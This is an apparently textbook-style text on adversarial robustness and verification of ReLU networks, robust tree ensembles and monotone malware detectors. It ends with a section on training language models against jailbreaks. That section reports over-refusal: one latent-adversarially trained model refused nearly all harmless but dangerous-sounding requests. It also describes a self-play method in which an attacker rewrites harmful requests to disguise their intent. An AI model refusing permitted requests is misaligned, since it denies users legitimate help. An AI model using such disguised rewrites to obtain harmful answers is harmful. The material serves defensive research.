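*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction short enough to check by hand. It starts from *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied.

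The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. A literal is a variable or its negation, and its value $v$ is $x_i$ or $1-x_i$. Each clause gets four ReLU units, which contribute

$$\frac23\sum_{j=1}^{3}\text{ReLU}\Big(v_j-\frac12\Big)-\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{3}-\frac13\Big)$$

to the output. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and $k$ of the clause's literals are true. The first part equals $k/3$. The second subtracts $(k-1)/3$ if $k$ is at least 1, and nothing otherwise. A satisfied clause therefore adds $1/3$ and an unsatisfied one adds 0.

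The adversary could also try fractions, but they don't help. Let $\delta_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. After some algebra, the total output equals

$$-\frac13\sum_{\text{literals}}\delta\;+\sum_{\text{clauses}}\min\Big\{\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{3},\ \frac13\Big\}.$$

Rounding every input to the nearer end removes the first term, the penalty. It lowers the second term only through clauses that are false after rounding. Before rounding, each such clause contributed at most a third of the sum of its three $\delta$'s, and the penalty subtracted at least the total of these contributions. So rounding never lowers the output, and the maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore let us decide in polynomial time whether all the clauses can be true together.

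The construction uses a single hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes the complementary task, proving that no attack exists, as coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

Approximating the answer is also hard. In 2018 Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues measured the size of an attack by the sum of its absolute changes. They showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the size of the smallest successful attack to within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ for a network with $n$ units. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because it is already hard to tell whether the output can be positive.

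Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers including the output, and at most $n$ units per hidden layer has on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions. For fixed $d$ and $\ell$, this number is polynomial in $n$, so an algorithm can list the regions and solve the problem on each one. But with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives about $10^{51}$ regions. Froese and colleagues prove that such enumeration is essentially the best possible, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. They also show that depth alone makes the problem NP-hard, even for a network with a single input.

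Soltanalian argues that adding a little noise to the weights does not, in general, make the hard networks easy to verify. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of the clauses false, and it is NP-hard to tell the two kinds apart. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the two cases lie on opposite sides of the threshold, each at least $m/60$ away from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias almost never moves the output that far. An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. This result is about the worst starting network, so it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

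### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can postpone the binary variables by letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $s$ from the constraints leaves

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le\frac{u(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the unit's graph between $l$ and $u$. For $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the upper line is $z=3(a+1)/4$. It meets the ReLU at both ends, at heights 0 and 3. At $a=0$ the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. The gap is widest at this point, where its general formula is $-lu/(u-l)$.

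The relaxed problem still allows every real attack, so its maximum is an upper bound on the lead. We can find this maximum with a linear programme. In the two-unit network, the relaxed adversary chooses $x=0$, sets the first unit's output to 0.75 and leaves the second at 0.

| Method | Upper bound on the wrong class's lead | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 2.5 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.25 | No |
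| Exact solution | $-0.5$ | Yes |

The interval bound is so loose because it allows the first unit to output 3 while the second outputs 0, although both depend on the same $x$. Neither positive bound shows that an attack exists, because each is the value of a game with a stronger adversary who can tamper with the hidden units as well as the input.

### Branch and bound

To close the gap, the verifier splits the problem into two branches, one where a chosen unit is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is linear within each branch, so its triangle shrinks to a line segment.

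In the example, splitting on the first unit is enough to give a certificate, which the triangle relaxation alone could not. If the unit is inactive, then $x\le0$ and the lead is at most $-0.5$. If it is active, then $x\ge0$, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and the second outputs at least $2x$, so the lead is at most $-x-0.5$. The lead is therefore negative in both cases.

In a larger network, the verifier discards every branch with a negative upper bound and splits the others again. It stops early if it finds a real attack. Each split also narrows the ranges in later layers, which may make other units stable. This process, called *branch and bound*, always ends with the right answer if the arithmetic is exact. It may need $2^n$ branches, but a single negative bound can rule out a huge number of patterns at once.

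Katz and colleagues used the same idea in a different form, extending the simplex algorithm for linear programmes. Their method lets some units temporarily violate $z=\max(0,a)$ and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only when it has to, and many units never need a split.

### How large a network can exact methods handle?

Earlier tools had verified networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and recommends whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

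Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used the mixed-integer encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They computed tight bounds that left far fewer binary variables, which let them verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at $\varepsilon=0.1$, they solved the inner problem for every test image, finding an attack for 4.38% of the images and a certificate for the rest. This gave the classifier's exact robust accuracy.

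*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports later progress in such methods. The main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems with time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses branch and bound, but usually passes linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor instead of calling a linear-programming solver at every branch. The lower side of the triangle can be any line $z\ge\alpha a$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the tool uses gradient ascent to find the values of $\alpha$ that give the tightest bound.

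| Problems | Parameters per network | Number of problems | Solved by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | up to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
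| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Three tools solved all the aircraft problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in about two seconds. The tools also did well on 3-SAT, which doesn't conflict with NP-hardness because the formulas were random and had at most 100 variables.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units stable. The transformers are tiny, but they contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 problems had removed the images that simple bounds could certify, so the 80% refers to the harder cases. One set of problems came from ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. The rewritten networks are harder to verify even though the worst attack hasn't changed.

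A baseline that tries PGD and then computes bounds without splitting solved 46% of the problems but found only 544 proofs. Most of the proofs therefore needed more elaborate software, which is prone to bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner had one such error, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

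Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but false ones would be hard to detect because the designers had filtered out the images on which PGD found an attack. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually be required to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

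### Training on the upper bound

Running branch and bound at every training step would take far too long. The learner can instead train on the upper bound itself. For a given input, cross-entropy depends only on the leads of the wrong classes. It equals $\log\big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\text{lead}_j}\big)$ and rises with each of them. Let $U_{ij}(\theta)$ be an upper bound on the lead of class $j$ over all permitted changes to example $i$. The learner solves

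$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y_i}e^{U_{ij}(\theta)}\Big),$$

and the value of this objective is never below the robust risk. In the two-unit network, the worst-case loss is 0.47, but the learner would see 0.83 with the triangle bound and 2.58 with intervals. It can lower these figures by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter, for example by adjusting the weights so that fewer units are unstable. The result is a network with many certificates, which may not be the network with the lowest robust risk. The outer problem is also still nonconvex.

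Three versions of this idea appeared at about the same time:

- Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used the triangle relaxation. Any feasible solution to the dual of a linear programme gives a valid bound, and they found a good one with a single backward pass through a network much like the original. Their MNIST network had a provable error below 5.8% at $\varepsilon=0.1$.
- Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used a semidefinite programme, which can capture relations between units. It covered networks with one hidden layer, and at the same radius it guaranteed an error of at most 35%.
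- Sven Gowal and colleagues trained on interval bounds, which cost little more than running the network twice.

### What a unit-by-unit relaxation cannot express

The triangle is the best convex description of a single unit, but it leaves out how units depend on each other. For example, a network can compute $\max(x,y)$ as $y+\text{ReLU}(x-y)$. If $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, the unit's input ranges from $-1$ to 1, and the triangle allows an output of up to $(x-y+1)/2$. At $x=y=1$ the bound on the whole expression is therefore 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

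Rewriting the network does not solve this. In 2024 Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for a function such as $\max(x,y)$ gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. The theorem does not rule out nearly exact bounds, and earlier work had shown that for any continuous function, some network has interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. But such a network may be huge, and nothing suggests that training would find it.

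The limit also matters for networks that people train in practice. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best possible unit-by-unit bounds. These were not much better than the bounds from faster methods, and a large gap remained between what they could certify and what attacks could break. Closing that gap requires splitting units or describing several of them jointly, both of which take more computation.

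### Tighter bounds can train worse

Networks trained on interval bounds, the loosest of all, often end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter relaxations. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the loss the learner is trying to minimise, so one would expect it to train a better network. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attributed this paradox in 2022 to how the bounds behave as the weights change.

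Some fast relaxations replace the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, $z\ge a$ if $u>-l$ and $z\ge0$ otherwise. If a unit's range changes from $[-1,\,1.01]$ to $[-1,\,0.99]$, the lower line switches, and its value at $a=-1$ jumps from $-1$ to 0. A tiny change in the weights can then cause a jump in the training loss that the gradient does not reflect. Interval bounds change continuously. Other tight relaxations do too, but they depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes them harder to minimise. So the relaxation that gives the tightest bound on a fixed network is not necessarily the best one to use for training.

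The strongest recent methods combine an estimate of the worst-case loss from a PGD attack, which is usually too low, with one from interval bounds, which is too high. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, minimises a weighted average of the two. This average is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to provide the certificates after training.

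### Certified and empirical accuracy

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which they describe as state of the art. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image to find a certificate or an attack. Each network's true robust accuracy is therefore at least its certified accuracy, and at most its certified accuracy plus the share of undecided images.

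| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

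At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the verifier leaves too many inputs undecided to tell yet which of the two networks is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the other. The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, mostly slow or undecided ones, and the winner solved 38.

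At 8/255, by contrast, the best empirical defences withstand the known attacks on about 71% of CIFAR-10 images, twice the certified figure of 35.5%. Those defences used far more training data, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but weak verification explains very little of the difference. Only 1.3% of the images are undecided, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, and a faster verifier could add little more than one percentage point. At this radius, the learner loses accuracy mainly during training, in exchange for a network that is easy to bound. The certified network's clean accuracy is only 57%, compared with 93% for the best empirical defence. Larger gains would have to come from better training or from architectures that make the worst attack easy to bound.

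## Models built so that the attack is easy to compute

A verifier for a ReLU network has to search because each unit combines many inputs, which makes the best change to one input depend on how the adversary changes the others. Some models are designed to avoid this, and the simplest use one feature at a time.

### Decision stumps

A *decision stump* returns one score if a chosen feature is below a threshold and another if it is not. One stump is a weak classifier, but *boosting* adds many of them together, fitting each new stump to the errors of the sum so far. The sign of the total gives the prediction. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to compute the exact robust loss of such a sum when every feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$.

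The stumps that use the same feature add up to a step function of that feature. To attack a positive example, the adversary finds the lowest step within reach on each feature, and the sum of these minima is the lowest possible score. With $T$ stumps, sorting the thresholds and checking the steps takes time proportional to $T\log T$. This method works because the maximum norm limits the change to each feature separately. If one limit applied to the total change, the adversary would have to decide how to divide it among the features, which is the same knapsack problem the spammer faces.

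During training, once a new stump's feature and threshold are fixed, its two scores enter every margin linearly. The robust loss is therefore convex in those scores, as it is for linear models, and the learner can find the best pair.

Boosting often uses the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$ for a margin $m$. If $p$ positive and $q$ negative examples all receive the score $s$, their total loss is $pe^{-s}+qe^{s}$. This is lowest at $s=\frac12\log(p/q)$, where it equals $2\sqrt{pq}$. Suppose there are 14 examples, each with one feature whose value the adversary can move by up to 0.1. Three negatives and one positive lie below 0.4, another negative lies at 0.44, and eight positives and one negative lie at 0.66 or above.

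| Threshold | Attack | Positive and negative on the left | Positive and negative on the right | Best scores | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | No | 1 and 4 | 8 and 1 | $-0.69$ and $1.04$ | 9.66 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 1 and 3 | 8 and 2 | $-0.55$ and $0.69$ | 11.46 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 1 and 4 | 8 and 1 | $-0.69$ and $1.04$ | 9.66 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the adversary pushes the example at 0.44 across it. If the learner keeps the scores from the first row, its loss under attack is 11.99. Changing the scores reduces this loss a little, but moving the threshold to 0.55 stops the adversary from pushing any example across. Both thresholds give the same loss in ordinary training, because no example lies between them.

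For each feature, the learner only needs to try about $2n$ thresholds with $n$ examples, which takes time proportional to $n^2T\log T$. It then keeps the best stump across all features. Each new stump is the best possible addition, but the earlier ones stay fixed, so the finished ensemble may not have the lowest robust loss of all ensembles of its size.

### Trees and ensembles of trees

A decision tree makes several such comparisons in a row, and each of its leaves covers a box of inputs. The adversary can find the worst attack on a single tree by checking whether each leaf's box overlaps the perturbation set and picking the worst score among those that do. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves. Fitting the best tree, however, is NP-complete even without an adversary.

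For an ensemble, the adversary needs one input that falls into a low-scoring leaf of many trees at once. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) finds the nearest successful attack by mixed-integer programming, but the problem is NP-hard in general. Andriushchenko and Hein instead let the adversary attack each tree separately and add up the lowest scores. This can be too pessimistic. Suppose one tree gives $-1$ below 0.5 and $2$ above it, and another does the reverse. The total is always 1, but adding the two lowest scores gives $-2$.

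The bound can be computed fast enough to use in training. The learner grows each tree greedily, one split at a time, and then prunes it so that the bound on the training loss goes down with every tree. For the robust trees, the bound on the test error was at most half a percentage point above the exact value on all eight two-class data sets.

The table compares these models with ordinary boosted trees and with a 2019 method by Hongge Chen and colleagues that approximates the inner maximum during training, without a guarantee. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the exact error under the worst attack.

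| Data and radius | Ordinary trees | Chen and colleagues' trees | Robust stumps | Robust trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 5.1%, 10.9% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 31.8% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6, 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 3.0%, 9.2% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Sandals or sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7%, 99.8% | 3.1%, 13.2% | 5.7%, 10.8% | 3.6%, 8.0% |

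Robust training added at most 4.6 percentage points to the trees' clean error on the eight data sets, and on one it lowered the error slightly. This loss of accuracy is small relative to the protection gained, but the loss is much larger on photographs. Robust trees classified only 41.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and had a certified accuracy of 25.3% at a radius of 8/255. The best certified network in the previous section reached 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy on the same test, and ordinary networks classify more than 95% of clean images correctly. Trees that split on single pixels are poorly suited to recognising objects in photographs, and Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data.

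### Classifiers that cannot be fooled by additions

Malware authors can easily add features to a program, such as references to functions it never calls, but removing features may break the program. A classifier is *monotone* if adding a feature never lowers the malware score. An adversary who can only add features cannot lower this score, so leaving the file unchanged is an optimal attack. On malicious files, the robust loss therefore equals the ordinary loss, however many features the adversary can add.

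A linear model is monotone when none of its weights is negative. This constraint is convex, so the learner's problem with the hinge loss stays convex.

The drawback is that nothing in a file can count as evidence that it is harmless. Inigo Incer and colleagues built a monotone malware classifier in 2018, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that this property reduced its temporal detection rate by 13%. The classifier was also monotone on harmless files, where the property gives no protection against evasion.

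Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, get monotonicity from the way the network combines features. Many detectors add up the contributions of a file's features, so enough harmless-looking ones can outweigh the malicious ones. With *max-pooling*, the network keeps only the largest value in each position, and an added feature can raise that value but never lower it. If the layers after the pooling are also monotone, the whole score is too. In their tests, state-of-the-art attacks never evaded monotone detectors, even when the adversary knew the model and had adapted to it. But they also report that monotone detectors are often significantly less accurate on unaltered files.

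The choice of features can reduce that loss of accuracy. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of the features. For example, the processing can output a single feature, the robust classifier's own decision. Since the attacker cannot turn a "malicious" decision into a "harmless" one, a classifier that repeats it is monotone. So monotonicity need not reduce accuracy, but the learner still has to find the right processing. The paper's method, ERDALT, learns the processing together with the monotone classifier.

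### Networks that are convex in their input

Monotone classifiers protect only against additions. The detector in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) protects against small changes of any kind, but it too protects only one class. It flags an input $x$ when its score $g(x)$ is positive, where $g$ is a convex function.

A ReLU network is convex in its input if, in every layer after the first, the weights on the previous layer's outputs are non-negative. The first layer can have any weights, because a linear function is convex. Later layers preserve convexity because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function.

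A convex function never falls below its tangent, and the definition of the dual norm limits how far the tangent can drop:

$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g(x)+\nabla g(x)^\top\delta\ \ge\ g(x)-\|\nabla g(x)\|_*\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*},$$

so no smaller change can make the detector miss this input. The certificate takes one pass through the network to compute the score and one to compute the gradient, and it works for any norm. At a corner of $g$, any subgradient will do.

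For example, let $g(x)=x^2-1$ and let the input be 3. The score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is $8/6\approx1.33$. This is valid but not exact, because the score only reaches zero at $x=1$, a distance of 2 from the input. The learner can get an exact answer by minimising $g$ over the perturbation set, which is a convex problem. An adversary who wants a harmless file flagged would have to maximise $g$ instead, which is hard in general, so the guarantee covers only one class.

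For difficult images, Pfrommer and colleagues first apply a fixed feature map that outputs each pixel's difference from the mean and the absolute value of that difference. The score may then no longer be convex in the original input, so minimising it exactly may be hard again. The certificate still holds if the learner divides the radius by the largest factor by which the map can stretch distances.

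On photographs of cats and dogs, computing a certificate took about 2 milliseconds, while α,β-CROWN took about 9 seconds to check one radius on a smaller network. With a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the certified radii were similar to or better than those of the other methods on all four data sets. Under the Euclidean and maximum norms, they were comparable but not the best. For one malware data set, a certificate of radius $r$ covers any change to $r$ bytes of a file. Pfrommer and colleagues call this mostly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

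Convexity reduces accuracy. Without the feature map, Pfrommer and colleagues' network correctly classified only 73.4% of its own training images of cats and dogs, where guessing would give 50%. They found that no cat image in the training set is a weighted average of the dog images, or the reverse, and proved that in that case some input-convex network fits all the training images. Gradient descent did not find such a network. The outer problem is still nonconvex in the weights, and they leave open how to train an input-convex network that reaches 100%.

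### Does difference-of-convex programming find the worst attack?

If a two-layer ReLU network has output weights of both signs, its score is a difference of two convex functions of the input and is not itself convex. For a given example, the units with positive weights in the margin sum to a convex function $p(\delta)$, and the others sum to $-q(\delta)$, where $q$ is also convex, so the margin is $p(\delta)-q(\delta)$. Other common activation functions can also be written as a difference of two convex functions.

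Maurya and colleagues use this to attack such networks. Their method replaces $q$ by its tangent at the current attack, which leaves a convex function that is never below the true margin. It minimises that function over the perturbation set, takes the result as the new attack, and repeats, so the true margin never increases. They say the method converges to the global minimum for any norm and any activation function.

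A network with two units disproves this. Let the score be

$$1.5-\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(-x),$$

and take a positive example at $x=0$ with a radius of 1. Then $q(\delta)=\text{ReLU}(\delta)+2\,\text{ReLU}(-\delta)$. If the search starts at any positive $\delta$, the tangent of $q$ has slope 1, so the next attack is $\delta=1$, and there the method stops. The margin is 0.5 and the example appears to be robust. But $\delta=-1$ gives a margin of $-0.5$, which is an error.

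The misunderstanding probably comes from the term "global convergence", which in this literature usually means that a method converges from any starting point, not that it reaches a global optimum. Such methods generally guarantee only convergence to a critical point. An efficient exact method would also imply that P equals NP, because the 3-SAT networks in the previous section have only one hidden layer.

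The paper observes that the problem is convex when $q$ is zero, so the method is exact in that case. With ReLU units, $q$ is zero when every output weight has the same sign as the label, which is the input-convex case. For other networks, the method can still be a useful heuristic. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 bag-of-words features, training against these attacks raised the accuracy of a two-layer ReLU network from 70.7% to 75.9%, while training with random changes of the same kind left it at 70.7%.

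### Rewriting the training of a two-layer network as a convex problem

The learner's side of the game can also become convex. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) showed this for two-layer ReLU networks without an adversary. The network computes $\sum_j\alpha_j\,\text{ReLU}(u_j^\top x)$, and the learner adds the usual penalty $\frac\beta2\sum_j(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2)$ to a convex loss.

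A unit is active on some of the $n$ training inputs and inactive on the rest. In this section, a pattern records which inputs activate a single unit, whereas the verifiers in the previous section used the pattern of all the units on one input. Once the pattern is fixed, the unit's outputs are linear in its weights. Let $d_{ik}$ be 1 if pattern $i$ is active on example $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_{ik} = 2d_{ik} - 1$.

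The products $\alpha_ju_j$ are what make the original problem nonconvex. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, the learner can replace the product by a single vector $v=\alpha_ju_j$. The cheapest way to split $v$ gives both factors the length $\sqrt{\|v\|_2}$, so the penalty becomes $\beta\|v\|_2$. A vector $w$ plays the same role for negative $\alpha_j$. Units with the same pattern and sign can merge without raising the penalty, so one $v_i$ and one $w_i$ per pattern are enough. The learner solves

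$$\min_{v,w}\ \sum_{k=1}^n\ell\Big(\sum_i d_{ik}\,x_k^\top(v_i-w_i),\,y_k\Big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{ik}\,x_k^\top v_i\ge0,\quad s_{ik}\,x_k^\top w_i\ge0\quad\text{for all } i,k.$$

The constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern. The problem is convex, and it has the same minimum as the original if the network is wide enough, which requires at most $n+1$ units.

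The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the data matrix has rank $r$, which is usually the number of features, there are at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

of them. For 40 examples with two features this is 80, but for 1,000 examples with 20 features it is about $10^{40}$. For a fixed rank the running time is polynomial in $n$. It is exponential in the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen note that no algorithm can avoid this unless P equals NP.

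### Adding the adversary

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, extend this to adversarial training with the hinge, squared and logistic losses. Their adversary can change each feature of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. Such a change could switch a unit on or off, and the convex problem would then compute the wrong score. They therefore require every unit to keep its pattern under all permitted changes:

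$$s_{ik}\,x_k^\top v_i\ge\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,\qquad s_{ik}\,x_k^\top w_i\ge\varepsilon\|w_i\|_1.$$

Near example $k$ the network is then a linear model with weights $c_k=\sum_id_{ik}(v_i-w_i)$, so the formula for linear attacks applies. With the hinge loss, the learner minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\max\big(0,\ 1-y_k\,x_k^\top c_k+\varepsilon\|c_k\|_1\big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big).$$

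This problem is convex, and for the network it produces, the worst attack on every training example is known exactly. But the network may not have the lowest robust loss, because the constraints exclude any network in which an attack can switch a unit. They would exclude the two-unit network in the previous section, which was robust at radius 2 even though both its units switched at zero. The minimum of the constrained problem is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum of the original robust problem.

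The list of patterns is also longer than before, with up to $2^n$ in the worst case, because it has to include patterns that appear only on altered data. Bai and colleagues sample the patterns instead of listing them all. They draw random weight vectors, record which examples activate each one, and do the same on copies of the data in which every feature has moved up or down by $\varepsilon$. Leaving out patterns can only raise the minimum further.

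Bai and colleagues' sampling theorem limits the chance that one more random pattern would lower the minimum found over the sampled patterns, but it doesn't limit how far that minimum is from the minimum over all patterns. For 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns are enough to be 90% confident that this chance is at most 10%. Their experiment with 600 small images of birds and ships used 36 patterns.

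In that experiment, the convex method was still more accurate than adversarial training with PGD, both on clean images and under attack. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it was minimising an upper bound. It did better than training on the linear-programming bound of Wong and Kolter, which gave 74.1% accuracy on clean images and 58.7% under PGD. Ordinary gradient training gave 79.6% and 45.6%. PGD training sometimes oscillated, which the convex method cannot do. However, the problems were tiny, with 147 features per image and at most 72 hidden units.

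Reaching the global minimum may be undesirable even when the learner can do it. In a test without an adversary, Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten twos from eights using the squared loss and 24 sampled patterns.

| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 seconds |
| Specialised convex solver, stopped after 10 steps | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 seconds |
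| General convex solver, run to the optimum | 1.1 | 70.99% | 14,879 seconds |

The network with by far the lowest training loss was the least accurate on new images, because it had overfitted. With the logistic loss, however, the fully optimised network was almost as accurate as the one trained by gradient descent, at 98.21% compared with 98.91%.

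## Language models trained against an adversary

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every next token, draws one, and repeats. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and the adversary looks for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. With 100,000 possible tokens there are $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and the adversary can't move gradually from one to another. The spammer's changes were discrete too, but each word contributed a fixed amount to the filter's score, whereas the effect of a word in a language model depends on all the others.

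A norm ball doesn't describe the permitted changes either, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. In training, another language model, the *judge*, usually decides whether a rewritten prompt still has the same intent and whether the answer is harmful. The judge can make mistakes, which then affect which rewrites are permitted and how answers are scored.

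### Perturbing vectors instead of words

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and each layer turns these lists into new ones. In 2024 Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary add small vectors to the embeddings, a method known as continuous adversarial training. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues did the same in the hidden layers, a method known as latent adversarial training. Both methods restrict the added vectors to a norm ball and find them by gradient ascent, as in attacks on image classifiers.

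But the ball no longer contains the real attacks. Suppose the embeddings of different words are at least 1 apart. A ball of radius 0.1 around a prompt then contains no other prompt. A much larger ball contains some word substitutions and a vast number of points that match no text, but it still excludes every longer prompt. So even a proof that the model is safe throughout the ball would not cover an adversary who writes text, and gradient ascent does not provide one.

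Perturbing the hidden layers is more promising, because a prompt can affect the answer only through them. A large enough perturbation there could imitate any jailbreak. It could also make a harmless request look harmful, so a model trained against such perturbations may learn to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of over-refusal in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with latent adversarial training gave almost no harmful answers, but its compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The paper was testing a rival to its own method, and the near-total collapse in Llama's compliance may be due as much to the settings as to the method.

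### One model on both sides

The method of Liu and colleagues, Self-RedTeam, works with text directly. A single model plays both roles, under different instructions. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to disguise which it is, without changing the intent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge then labels the prompt as harmful or not, the answer as harmful or not, and the answer as a refusal or not. With positive rewards $r_h$ for harmlessness and $r_f$ for refusing correctly, the defender receives:

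| Prompt | Harmless answer, no refusal | Refusal | Harmful answer, no refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | $r_h-r_f$ | $r_h+r_f$ | $-r_h-r_f$ |
| Harmless | $r_h+r_f$ | $r_h-r_f$ | $-r_h+r_f$ |

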